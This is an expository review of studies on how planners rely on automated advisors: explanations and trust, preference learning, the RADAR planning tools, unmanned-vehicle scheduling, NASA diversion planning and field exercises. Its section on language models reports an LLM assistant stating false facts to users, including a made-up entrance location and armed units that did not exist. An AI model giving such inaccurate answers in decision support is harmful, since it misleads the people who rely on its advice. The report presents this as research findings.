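In the first experiment, participants knew about their current route but not the alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit, and participants with the most information accepted wrong recommendations about as often as those with no explanation. The groups did not differ in how often they rejected correct recommendations. In Bhaskara's analysis of all decisions together, showing the reason had only a marginal advantage, so the result is clearer for over-reliance than for overall performance.

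The age of the report was probably harmful because participants didn't know what to do with it. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened since, and a busy participant who couldn't tell which was more likely may have left the decision to the program. If so, the harm came from the ambiguity of the added detail rather than the amount of information. Wright and colleagues increased both at once, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. Another group could see the report's age with an interpretation, such as "fog in this area usually clears within an hour". If this group caught as many errors as the participants who saw only the reason, ambiguity would be the better explanation.

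Trust was again a poor guide to choosing a display. According to Bhaskara, participants who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations but reported the lowest trust, while those who also saw the report's age reported the highest trust. The differences in trust were small.

In the second experiment, participants could see possible problems on both routes. Showing the program's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between people mattered more. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency toward complacency did better than the others when the program gave its reasons, but not when it gave none. The 2018 review suggests that the reasons may have harmed people who were prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

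One interpretation is that an explanation partly replaces information the planner lacks. Participants who could see only one route learned something from the words "dense fog", while those who could see the conditions on both routes learned much less and may have treated the explanation as a reason to stop looking. A dispatcher with good weather displays is more like the second group, so explanations may help her less than the first experiment suggests.

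An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, measured the quality of the plan instead of agreement with a recommendation. Participants chose among three routes at each checkpoint for a team of soldiers and, in one experiment, a robot that needed fuel and battery power. Those who saw the reasons behind the route information used less fuel than those with only the basic display. Fuel use for a third group, who saw both the reasons and predictions of total resource use, fell between the two. Battery use did not differ, and in a simpler version without the robot, the displays did not affect resource use. The fuel result could therefore be a chance finding among several comparisons.

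It is also unclear how explanations work when they do help. In the three-level model, they improve decisions by improving situation awareness. Only one of the experiments that Bhaskara reviewed measured situation awareness. Its participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and they understood the robot best when its display included predictions. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. But they did not decide whether to accept the robot's plans, so the study can't show that better understanding leads to better choices.

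### Explanations that raise trust but not accuracy

In a later experiment, explanations clearly affected trust but not decisions. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) analyzed data from 126 people recruited online. The task was identification rather than planning. Participants moved their own ship around a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was following it, either by closing in or by copying its movements. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to track many moves before they could be confident.

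Participants completed eight trials without help, then 16 with an automated aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half of them also saw the reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed theirs in 13 of the last 15 moves. They then completed two final trials without the aid.

| Measure | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Agreement with the aid, all aided trials | 86% | 88% |
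| Agreement when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Accuracy after the aid disappeared | 39% | 50% |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. Averaged over both groups, participants agreed with the aid in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. Some of that agreement may have been coincidence, because a ship that misled the aid could also mislead a person. But coincidental agreement is less likely with six ships to choose from than with two possible answers.

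The experiment leaves open whether explanations affected over-reliance. Judging from the reported test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of six percentage points runs from roughly −8 to 20, so the explanation could have reduced agreement with wrong advice somewhat or increased it a good deal. The result does rule out a large improvement, such as the 14-point gain in rejecting wrong advice when Mercado's participants saw predictions and uncertainty.

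When the explanation first appeared, participants took 2.3 seconds to make their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds for the previous one, so they did not simply ignore it. Patton and colleagues suggest that it may have told them something they could already see. Once participants had picked the right ship, they identified its behavior correctly 93% of the time, with or without the explanation. Alternatively, remembering the ships' movements may have left them too little attention to use the text.

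Mercado's participants may also have benefited more because they had messages that the software had not taken into account, so they could check its reasons against those messages. In the ship task, the aid used the same movements that the participant saw, and the participant had no independent evidence with which to challenge its count. Explanations may therefore help most when the planner has information that the program lacks. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same explanations but giving only one group an additional source of information.

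Overall, participants were right in 75% of the aided trials. The aid alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. They were also less accurate in the final two trials than in the first eight, so using the aid had not taught them to do the task better. The group that had seen explanations did somewhat better in those final trials, but with only two trials per person, the difference could easily be due to chance.

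One experiment with a weak explanation is weak evidence against explanations in general. Patton and colleagues cite two reviews and a meta-analysis, which found that performance typically improves when automation shows its reasons. They also cite studies that found no improvement and one in which transparency made performance worse. An explanation seems to help when it contains something the user needs and can interpret in the time available.

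### How an advisor expresses uncertainty

The wording of a forecast can affect a choice even when the content stays the same. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. A planner might dismiss the difference between two plans when it is given as probabilities but consider it decisive when it is given as odds.

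People also tend to avoid risk when a choice is described in terms of success and to accept more risk when it is described in terms of failure. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays show a mission's chance of success instead of its chance of failure. But this can push planners toward the safer plan. A program should at least describe all the plans in the same way. If it gave the plan it recommends a 90% chance of success and the alternative a 10% chance of failure, the wording could lead planners to prefer one plan even though both are equally likely to succeed.

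Research on the best format for presenting uncertainty is inconsistent. Some studies found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "one flight in twenty", than with probabilities, while others found no improvement. Chen and colleagues describe an air-traffic task in which Bass and colleagues displayed uncertainty as a range. This worked better than showing a single probability, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not make people significantly more accurate.

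A program can also show which of its inputs are doubtful. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, a display used green, yellow and red to show the reliability of information about travel time, exposure to threats and coverage of the target. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among participants with this display than among those without it. A yellow mark beside the storm forecast might be more useful to a dispatcher than an 85% rating for the whole route, because the dispatcher can see which input to check.

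### Disagreement over goals

A planner may understand a recommendation and still reject it because it doesn't reflect her priorities. The pilots who flew south of the storm near Dallas, for example, may have cared more about a wide margin of safety than about saving fuel. An explanation can reveal such a disagreement but can't settle it. A program that learns the planner's priorities, or asks for them, can change its recommendation to match.

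Suppose a dispatcher must choose between two routes around a storm. The southern route causes no delay but has a 5% chance of a diversion. The northern route adds six minutes and has a 2% chance of a diversion. Let *v* be the number of minutes of delay that she considers as bad as one diversion. The expected loss, in minutes, is then:

Southern route: 0.05*v*

Northern route: 6 + 0.02*v*

The northern route is better when *v* is greater than 200. If the program sets *v* at 100, it calculates a loss of 5 for the southern route and 8 for the northern one, and recommends going south. If the dispatcher's own value is 300, the loss is 15 for the southern route and 12 for the northern one, and she goes north. Both choices follow correctly from the same forecast.

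If the program learns that her value is 300, it will recommend the northern route and she will accept it. Whether this improves the decision depends on whose priorities should count. The recommendation is now better by her standard, but if the airline has good reasons to set *v* at 100, it loses 8 minutes instead of 5 when she follows it. An airline could let dispatchers adjust *v* only within limits, which would respect their judgment on close cases without letting each of them set company policy.

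Matching the planner's priorities also doesn't correct factual errors. Suppose the storm is moving north and the northern route has an 8% chance of a diversion. By the dispatcher's standard, that route's loss is then 30, twice that of the southern route. A program that uses her priorities but doesn't account for the storm's movement will still recommend the northern route. Because this advice agrees with her first inclination, she has less reason to check the storm again. Without matching, the program would have recommended the southern route, and the disagreement might have led her to check.

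### Learning priorities from choices

To match a planner's priorities, a program can infer them from her choices, each of which narrows the possibilities. A dispatcher who takes the northern route in the example appears to have a *v* above 200. If she later refuses a ten-minute detour that would reduce the chance of a diversion by four percentage points, her *v* appears to be below 250.

Inferring priorities from choices is difficult because choices also reflect beliefs. A dispatcher might have a *v* of 100, the same as the program's, but think the forecast understates the storm and put the southern route's risk at 12%. For her, going south has an expected loss of 12 and going north a loss of 8, so she goes north. The program still uses a risk of 5%, so it attributes her choice to a general preference for safety and estimates that her *v* is above 200. On a day when she trusts the forecast,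 it will recommend longer detours than she wants.

Asking for a reason could separate the two. Flyways does this when dispatchers dismiss a suggestion, though a hurried dispatcher may click the first reason on the list. Choices made after a recommendation are even harder to interpret, because the recommendation may have influenced them. If a planner follows a route because she fears blame for overriding it, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the program may treat her choice as evidence that she shares its priorities.

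A planner can also state her priorities directly. In an example from the 2018 review, a program reports which constraints it considered, and a planner who knows that one is unimportant can tell the program to ignore it. The interface in Stowers's experiment showed how heavily the software weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, which a planner would need to know to make such a correction. RADAR-X, a planning program, lets the planner ask "why not my plan?" In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, participants who recognized that a plan didn't fit the commander's intent could only switch to the other plan.

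The review treats two-way communication of this kind mainly as a proposal for future work. Barnes and colleagues describe an early experiment by Wang and colleagues with a simulated robot that estimated the user's preferences, used them in its decisions and explained what it did. In preliminary results, people who understood the basis for the robot's decisions followed fewer bad ones and were more willing to use a robot of low ability when that was appropriate. But the comparison concerned the explanations, so it doesn't show whether a robot with fixed priorities and the same explanations would have done as well.

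### Better decisions or only more acceptance

The most direct way to match advice to a planner is to give her back her own plan. Hilburn, Westin and Borst did this with air traffic controllers, showing them their own earlier solutions as automated advice. The method is useful for studying acceptance because the advice fits the controller's way of working. But it can't show that matching improves plans, since the advice contains nothing the controller hadn't already thought of. If controllers accept such advice more readily than equally good solutions from someone else, similarity affects acceptance independently of quality.

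Greater acceptance can make results worse. The discerning planner in the earlier example rejects 10% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice from an advisor that is right 80% of the time. If a familiar style of planning made her half as likely to reject any recommendation, those rates would fall to 5% and 25%.

| Effect of matching | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 82% | 84.6% |
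| She rejects half as much advice, and the advisor is no better | 91% | 82.3% |
| She rejects half as much advice, and the advisor is right 90% of the time | 93% | 90.4% |

In the second row, the dispatcher follows more advice but succeeds less often, because she accepts more of the advisor's errors. In the third, the advisor has learned her priorities, which also makes more of its recommendations right, and this improvement outweighs her reduced vigilance. An airline that recorded only how often dispatchers accepted suggestions would see an improvement in both cases.

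An experiment could separate these effects by giving planners some recommendations based on their own priorities and others based on different but reasonable ones. Within each set, some recommendations would use accurate facts and others would contain an error that the planner could discover, such as an outdated storm position. If matching priorities made planners accept more of the accurate recommendations but no more of the flawed ones, it would be working as its designers intend. If acceptance rose equally for both, planners would be relying on similarity instead of checking the facts.

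The experimenter would also need to record each planner's priorities before showing her any advice. Otherwise, a planner who adopted the program's trade-off between delay and safety would seem to have held it all along. The experimenter would also need to score each final plan twice, once by the planner's own standard and once by the organization's.

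## Simulations with working planning programs

In Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles, the researchers decided in advance which missions the software would get wrong. When a working program computes the advice, the errors come from the program's model instead.

A working program can also replan. If a fire commander sends her only ladder truck to the north side of a building, the program can start from that decision and work out what the remaining vehicles should do. She can also steer it by setting part of the plan herself or changing the program's goals.

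Two participants who start with the same scenario but make different first choices will soon see different recommendations. To report compliance separately for right and wrong advice, researchers would have to judge afterward whether each recommendation was right, so they tend to measure the final result or the time participants took.

The results of these simulations depend on both the quality of the program's plans and what people do with them. Researchers can test plan quality without participants by running the program on sample problems. To learn how planners respond to the advice, they need participants who are free to change or reject it.

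### How RADAR works

Grover and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning program for fire chiefs that works from a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterward. For example, sending an ambulance to a fire requires an ambulance at the hospital and an open road from the hospital to the fire. The effect is that the ambulance is at the fire. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that action and the goal holds at the end.

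When the chief selects a goal, RADAR identifies *landmarks*, the actions or conditions that every successful plan must include at some point. If no plan can succeed without alerting a certain fire station, alerting it is a landmark. The list of landmarks shows the chief what she can't avoid doing but leaves the rest of the plan open. RADAR also highlights the resources the goal will require, so she can notice a shortage early.

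As the chief adds actions to her plan, RADAR checks whether each one's preconditions hold and reports any that don't. It also checks whether the goal is still reachable. If there are too few engines for any plan to work, RADAR warns her and searches for the smallest change to the situation that would make the goal reachable, such as one more engine at a particular station.

Two buttons offer more direct help. "Fix" keeps the chief's actions in the order she chose and inserts whatever is missing. "Suggest" proposes actions that would complete the plan at the lowest cost. RADAR can also calculate how much one of the chief's own choices adds to the cost:

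Extra cost = cost of the best plan that includes the action − cost of the best plan

Suppose the fastest plan takes 30 minutes, and the fastest plan that uses the chief's preferred fire station takes 36. According to the model, her choice adds six minutes. But if she knows of a blocked road near the other station, her plan may still be faster.

RADAR can take such knowledge into account when the chief asks it to explain a plan. The program compares its own model with a model of what she believes and lists the fewest differences that explain its suggestion. She can accept or reject each one. In an example from the paper, RADAR's model required a commander to alert the station's chief before sending either rescuers or large engines. The commander accepted the rule for rescuers but rejected it for engines, and RADAR produced a new plan. The objection changed the model as well as the current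 plan, so it would affect later plans even if the commander was wrong about the engines.

### Testing the tools on students

Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so Grover and colleagues tested a related program, iPass, on university students. The task was to make a plan of study, which assigns courses to semesters and names a supervisory committee. The plan had to satisfy rules such as completing 30 credits and taking three courses in a specialty. Each participant made two plans for invented students, with 20 minutes for each. The analysis covers 56 people, 18 of whom had submitted a real plan of study before.

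This was an *ablation study*, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each part contributes. One group had only a button that reported whether the plan was valid. The other three groups also had error messages that named the problem with a particular step, suggestions that completed the plan, or both.

The group with both error messages and suggestions was significantly faster than the group with neither, on the first and second plans. The recorded times include filling in a feedback form, so they only approximate planning time. Neither tool made a significant difference alone. Grover and colleagues conclude that planners need the whole set of tools, but with 13 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either one alone.

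Satisfaction was lowest in the group with neither tool, where many people never produced a valid plan. Six people with error messages alone said they were happy with their final plan, compared with about seven people, or half the group, in each group that had suggestions. Suggestions therefore had little visible effect on satisfaction beyond that of error messages.

Students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times while making their first plan, and then deleted and added many courses. Grover and colleagues think the program missed preferences the students never stated. They still suggest that a finished draft gave people something useful to edit.

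Few students asked for an explanation of a suggested plan. Students averaged 0.14 requests in the group with suggestions alone and 0.91 in the group with both tools. Mercado's participants saw the program's reasons without asking, so his results may not carry over to explanations that planners have to request.

Both groups with error messages sped up most between their first and second plans, perhaps because they learned the rules from the messages. In an operations center, a validity check could likewise give planners immediate feedback on broken rules, but not on whether they had chosen well among valid plans.

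The study provides little evidence about over-reliance. The researchers wrote both the rules and the program's model of them, so its suggestions should have been valid, even if some were unwelcome. A fire chief would also have to watch for suggestions that fail because the model is wrong.

### When the planner proposes an alternative

In *RADAR-X* (2022), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues extended the program for planners who already have another plan in mind. The planner enters some actions she expected, in order, and asks why the suggested plan leaves them out. She doesn't have to supply a complete plan.

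RADAR-X first checks whether any valid plan can include her proposal. If one can but costs more than the suggested plan, the program reports the difference and lets her keep her version. If none can, it looks for the shortest explanation that rules her proposal out:

Find the smallest *E* such that no plan containing the proposal is valid in *M* + *E*

Here *M* is the planner's model of the situation and *E* is a set of facts to add to it. In the paper's example, a commander wants to send both small and large engines, and to post on social media as well as address the press. According to RADAR-X's model, sending small engines rules out large ones, and posting on social media rules out the press address. Either fact alone makes the proposal impossible, so the program's explanation includes only the one about the press.

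The proposal also tells the program something about what the commander wants, and RADAR-X can use it to revise the plan in three ways:

- **Nearest plan.** The program charges a high penalty for every proposed action it drops, and so keeps as many as possible. In the example it keeps the small engines and the press address, although the commander may care more about the other two actions.
- **Conflicts.** The program shows her each group of actions that can't go together and asks her to remove one.
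- **Compatible sets.** The program shows her the largest sets of her actions that can go together, and she chooses one. The example has four such sets, because she can combine either kind of engine with either kind of announcement.

The last two methods require more from the planner but let her decide the trade-off. They also take longer to compute. On the researchers' computer, each took about 30 seconds for this example, and the explanation took 51 seconds. That would have used more than half the time the strike planners in Boussemart's experiment had to respond to new orders.

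A more basic limitation is that RADAR-X treats the planner's disagreement as a gap in her knowledge. It assumes that its own model is correct and that it already has an accurate model of hers. A commander who knows that both kinds of engine can work together would receive an explanation based on a false rule. The explanation would still be useful if she recognized the rule as false and could correct it.

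The user study tested the explanations but not the three ways of revising a plan. Each of 35 students chose a plan for a simple delivery problem and then saw a different plan from the program. The program's plan looked invalid because the researchers had withheld two facts. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the program had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested its plan over all others.

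The 20 students received both missing facts at once, and 42% of them reportedly accepted the program's plan. Acceptance was 83% when students asked about their own plan, received one fact and then asked for the other. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that people understand an explanation better in parts. But students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. The percentages are also hard to interpret, since no whole number of people out of 20 comes to 42%. The program's plan was always right given both facts, so the study can't show whether such explanations would also persuade people to accept a bad plan.

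### Directing several vehicles

A planner can also guide a program while the mission is under way. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* (2010) compared three ways of dividing control between a person and a planning program in a military planning task, and found that none was clearly best on all measures. In later simulations led by Mary Cummings, then at MIT, the value of human input varied from one part of a mission to another, which helps explain the earlier result.

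In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues had each participant direct two unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed unmanned aircraft. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The participant chose which tasks to include in the plan, and a planning program assigned each one to a vehicle and scheduled it. The program used a kind of auction in which each vehicle bid according to how much a task would improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder got the task.

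When the program found a better schedule, a button lit up. Participants could then compare the new schedule with the current one, accept it, or drag in other tasks to see whether the vehicles could fit them in. They could also mark an area of the map for the vehicles to search.

For comparison, one person played an operator who accepted every schedule and never added a search. Participants who worked with the program changed about 30% of its schedules.

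| Part of the mission | Difference when participants guided the program |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no clear difference when new schedules came only every two minutes |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every replanning interval, and up to 50% more |
| Targets tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

This pattern is plausible given how the program worked. It planned only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible search paths grows quickly with their length, so it could miss a distant unsearched area that a person could see on the map. Tracking required quickly calculating where each target was going and which vehicle could return to it in time, which the program already did well. For hostile targets, the program kept the armed aircraft in position and the person only had to approve the strike, so human planning could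 improve little.

But the 50% figure is a poor guide to what an average planner would add, because the analysis includes only the nine of 31 participants who examined new schedules when the program prompted them. The other 22 ignored the prompts or responded only some of the time, and they performed significantly worse. Cummings and colleagues also mention their earlier finding that people who refuse to work with the program can make the overall results worse. A comparison that included all 31 participants might find a much smaller benefit.

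It is also unclear whether participants helped by changing schedules or by adding searches, since they did both and the obedient operator did neither. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting one group add searches but not change schedules. If that group found as many targets as people with full control, the benefit would come from adding searches rather than from changing schedules.

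### Changing the program's objectives

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) used the same simulation to test whether it helps to let people change the program's goals during a mission. The five goals were covering area, carrying out the participant's own searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

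The 30 participants, mostly students, worked with one of three versions of the program. Its priorities were fixed in one version. In another, participants could select one goal at a time, and in the last, any combination of goals. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and most unselected goals had a weight of 0.05. Suppose the program adds up the weighted scores of two plans:

| Goals selected | Plan A (coverage 0.8, tracking 0.3) | Plan B (coverage 0.4, tracking 0.9) |
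|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.815 | 0.445 |
| Tracking only | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The program would recommend Plan A to someone who selected only coverage and Plan B to someone who selected tracking or both.

Adjustable goals made no significant difference to the area searched, the number of targets found, the time spent tracking them or the number of hostile targets destroyed over the whole mission. With ten people per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. People who could select several goals seemed to follow the situation better, though. They were more accurate than the fixed-priority group at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived, and they answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could select only one goal.

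In a mission whose orders changed every five minutes, people who could select only one goal at a time found the most targets during the first five minutes, when finding targets was the top priority. But three of the ten people in that group destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. That group also changed goals an average of 28 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues suggest that the extra steps created more chances for error, though a difference of three people could be due to chance.

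Participants who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, even though their overall results were no better. One of them still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." People may therefore change a program's goals to get a particular plan, regardless of their actual priorities.

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft, with instructions to destroy valuable targets quickly. The best plans by that standard came from a version of the planning program that didn't let people change its goals. But participants said afterward that they had also considered risk, so some lower-scoring plans may have been deliberate trade-offs.

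Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing plan quality separately. Research & Development World reports an experiment in which researchers turned students' planning strategies into constraints for programs that had won planning competitions, testing one student's strategies at a time. The programs' results improved by an average of 10% to 16%, depending on the type of problem. Human strategies can therefore improve computed plans, but nobody in this experiment had to decide whether to use those plans.

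### Choosing an airport for a diverted flight

NASA tested adjustable priorities with people who more closely resembled the intended users. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues recruited four dispatchers and two airline pilots for *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017). Each participant monitored up to 30 aircraft from a simulated ground station and arranged about six diversions per 50-minute session, for reasons such as bad weather or a sick passenger. A planning program ranked the possible airports.

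Each participant worked one session with the basic station and one with added *teaming features*, which NASA designed to make working with the program more like working with a colleague. These features showed each airport's scores on factors such as flying time, fuel and medical care, and the weight the program gave each factor. Participants could change the weights and rerun the ranking. An electronic checklist also divided the tasks between the person and the software.

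In one medical emergency, the program ranked Cheyenne, Wyoming, first because it had a trauma center three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center was farther from the airport. A dispatcher who thought landing quickly mattered more could raise the weight on arrival time and see whether Denver moved up.

All six participants preferred the station with the teaming features. They were more confident in the diversions they chose with it, giving an average rating of 7.8 out of 9, compared with 6.3 for the basic station. Their ratings of the program's recommendations rose from 5.3 to 6.7, but with so few people this difference was not significant. With either station, they were lukewarm about relying on the program without hesitation, but agreed they would rely on it for a very hard task with little time.

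Both versions of the station showed the program's written reasons for the recommended airport, so the study is weaker evidence for explanations than the list of features might suggest. It tested the scores, weights and checklists only as a package, and therefore can't show which of them participants valued.

Strybel, Keeler and colleagues examined workload and eye movements in the same simulation. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017), they report that workload was lower with the teaming features but that participants took longer to send new flight plans to the aircraft. Shively (2017), also of NASA, likewise says the data suggest both advantages and disadvantages. Participants may have taken longer because they considered more airports, or only because they had more to read and adjust. Researchers would need independent judgments of the chosen airports to tell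 which. Better choices might justify a short delay when there is a storm at the destination, but not when a passenger is in cardiac arrest.

### Language models as advisors

RADAR and the vehicle scheduler can recommend only actions that their designers have defined. A *large language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can propose a plan from a written description of the situation and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Military researchers have tried such models for *course-of-action analysis*, which means devising and comparing possible responses.

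Language models can produce good plans. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Goecks and Waytowich in which language models did about as well in simulated wargames as software trained specifically for the task, and better when they received human feedback. The 2025 paper's own experiment examined what people do with such advice.

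In a simulation, ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a secure site against intruders, attacks and other hazards. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. One language model wrote an overall plan at the start, which took about two minutes. A second turned this plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds of new events, and a third answered questions. Each participant worked with and without these models, in an easy scenario with five threats and a busy one with 14. The table gives the average share of threats that participants investigated and resolved.

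| Scenario | Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Investigated | 100% | 96% |
| Easy | Resolved | 80% | 76% |
| Busy | Investigated | 84% | 67% |
| Busy | Resolved | 42% | 41% |

Only the drop in investigated threats in the busy scenario was statistically significant. With the assistant, participants left about two more of the 14 threats unexamined. They resolved about as many threats as they did without it and responded no faster.

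The researchers judged the assistant's suggestions mostly credible, so bad advice is probably not the main reason. Participants spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant's text, and they spent about a quarter less time than before looking at the map. They had to read full sentences while new threats appeared elsewhere on the screen. They could also ask questions, but they asked only about one substantial question per session. Price and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for people to need much advice.

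The lack of improvement is more striking because the assistant had an unfair advantage. The first model had been given the files that defined the scenario, including events that had not happened yet, and participants could get it to reveal them. But it had no data on where the vehicles were, which limited its advice about which threat to deal with first.

The assistant gave some false answers, including a made-up location for the site's main entrance. It also told a participant that more armed units were available, although its instructions listed only one. A planning program like RADAR would not schedule a vehicle missing from its list of resources. Price and colleagues recommend checking a language model's output against the scenario's rules and physical limits. This check could catch the claim about extra armed units, but it would catch the wrong entrance location only if the checking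 program had an accurate map.

Participants rated the assistant as less reliable and less trustworthy in the busy scenario, when help would matter most and when watching the assistant hurt their performance most. The experiment used ten novices and a rough text display, so it can't establish how trained officers would respond to a well-designed version. It also used OpenAI models from 2024, including o1 and GPT-4o. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they would still take attention away from the map if they presented their advice as paragraphs of text. An experiment could test this by giving two groups identical suggestions, one as text and the other as routes and symbols on the map. If the second group investigated as many threats as people without an assistant, the text display would be the more likely cause of the drop in threats investigated.

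## Exercises with practitioners and records from systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far tested one person at a screen, and nothing outside the laboratory depended on the plan. In a working center, the planner's decision goes to other people, who may refuse it, and a poor decision can lead to financial losses or deaths. Evidence from such settings comes from field trials, exercises with officers and emergency managers, and companies' records of when staff departed from the software's advice.

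### Two trials with a disaster-response team

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes two trials of a planning program in a game played on a university campus. Players on foot had to evacuate targets (victims, animals and dangerous materials) before a virtual radioactive cloud covered the area. Each player was a medic, soldier, firefighter or transporter, and each target needed two players with the right combination of roles. Coordinators at a headquarters could see the whole cloud, while players had only a radiation reading for their own location. The program paired up players and assigned each pair a target, to rescue as many targets as possible with the least travel.

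In one trial, the program sent its assignments straight to the players' phones, and headquarters could intervene only by text message. Sixteen people, mostly students, took part. In the other trial, a coordinator at headquarters saw the assignments first and could approve them, edit them or ask for a new plan. Each trial had two sessions.

| Who responded to the assignments | Assignments | Accepted unchanged | Changed or rejected | No full reply |
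|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players, directly from the program | 51 | 24 | 11 | 16 |
| Coordinator, from the program | 45 | 34 | 11 | – |
| Players, after the coordinator's approval | 39 | 30 | 1 | 8 |

"No full reply" means that at least one of the two players did not respond. The 39 assignments in the last row include five that the coordinators wrote themselves.

When assignments came directly from the program, players mainly resisted those that would break up a team. Existing pairs followed 21 of the 23 assignments that kept them together. Players followed half of the assignments to change partners between tasks, but only 22% of those that interrupted a task already under way. Such interruptions accounted for 10 of the 11 rejections. Players followed only one of the 17 assignments that paired players who were far apart.

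The program's model included travel distance but not the effort of finding a new partner across the campus or the awkwardness of leaving the current one. One player received two new assignments within six seconds while walking to a target, and the player's partner asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" After an interruption, another team agreed to ignore all further instructions. The plans were worse for the players than the program calculated, so refusing them was not necessarily under-reliance.

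But rejecting a recommendation also caused problems for people the player couldn't see. The program then recalculated the whole plan, so teams elsewhere could receive new tasks for no apparent reason. In the laboratory, a planner who rejects advice usually affects only her own score.

Button presses also did not fully record reliance. Players accepted 47% of the direct assignments on their phones, but the compliance rates for the different kinds of assignment imply that they acted on about 59%. They completed six assignments without replies from both players. They also followed only 5 of the 16 instructions about tasks and teams that the human coordinators sent by text, so their noncompliance was not simply an aversion to taking orders from software. Fischer and colleagues found that players often missed, ignored or were confused by these messages.

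When assignments went through headquarters, coordinators approved about three-quarters of them unchanged. Their changes sometimes helped. In one case, two players were already walking to a target, but the program was about to reassign them because they had not both pressed "accept". The coordinator noticed and told the program to keep them on their task.

In another case, a coordinator called the program's opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two players died in the game, headquarters cancelled two assignments, and only one of the three replacements succeeded. The coordinator made the change to fetch the most distant targets first, but could not see why the program had chosen differently.

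Coordinators also approved some plans quickly and without discussion, and teams then split up unnecessarily. Fischer and colleagues compare this with automation bias. The behaviour resembles the laboratory finding that people check less after a run of good advice, but the evidence is a few observed episodes rather than a count of errors.

Players completed 28 of the 39 assignments that came through headquarters (72%), compared with 21 of the 51 that came directly from the program (41%). Fischer and colleagues caution that the interface also changed between the trials and that different people took part, so the difference may not be due entirely to having a person approve the plan. The completion rate is also biased toward the version with a coordinator, because assignments that the coordinator discards don't count as failures. The share of targets rescued was almost the same with the coordinator's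 approval (70%) as without it (71.8%). The coordinators seem to have spared players some unwelcome assignments, but there is no sign that they helped to rescue more targets.

### Naval officers at a tabletop

*Decision-Making in Disaster Relief Operations* (Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes, 2022) reports a tabletop exercise with 12 naval officers. All but one had some experience of disaster-management activities, unlike the players in the game, who knew little about disaster response. Each officer assigned ten response units to 20 incidents after a fictional natural disaster, first without advice. The officers then saw a solution from a system called THEMIS, with an explanation in tables, graphics and text.

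The four scenarios increased in difficulty. In the simplest, officers only had to minimize the total response time. The next also required units with the right skills, the third gave some incidents priority, and the last limited which units were available. After two minutes, the researchers asked the officers to switch to a pen of another color, to put them under mild pressure.

Without advice, most officers produced plans that were considerably worse than the system's, as measured by response time and the other goals. Their plans came close only in the second scenario. The share who said they had decided mostly or entirely by intuition rose from 59% in the simplest scenario to 75% in the last two. Experienced officers therefore still needed help, at least with a problem that involves comparing many possible combinations.

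In every scenario, the officers most often answered 6, on a scale from 1 to 6, when asked whether the proposed solution was good enough. Their most common rating of how easy the task was stayed at 6 with advice, but without advice it fell from 4 in the first scenario to 1 in the last.

Officers could reject the system's solution, give a reason and propose another, but Simões-Marques and colleagues report only the officers' ratings, not how often they rejected a solution. The most common rating also shows little about how many people disagreed, because with 12 people and six possible ratings, 6 could be the most common rating even if only three people gave it.

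The study also didn't test whether officers would catch a poor plan, because the system's solutions were all *non-dominated*, meaning that no other solution was better on one goal without being worse on another. Every officer had worked on each problem before seeing the advice, which may have made the second attempt seem easier, and no comparison group made a second attempt without advice. The officers used linked slides that imitated the system, so they couldn't test it with changes of their own, as planners often do.

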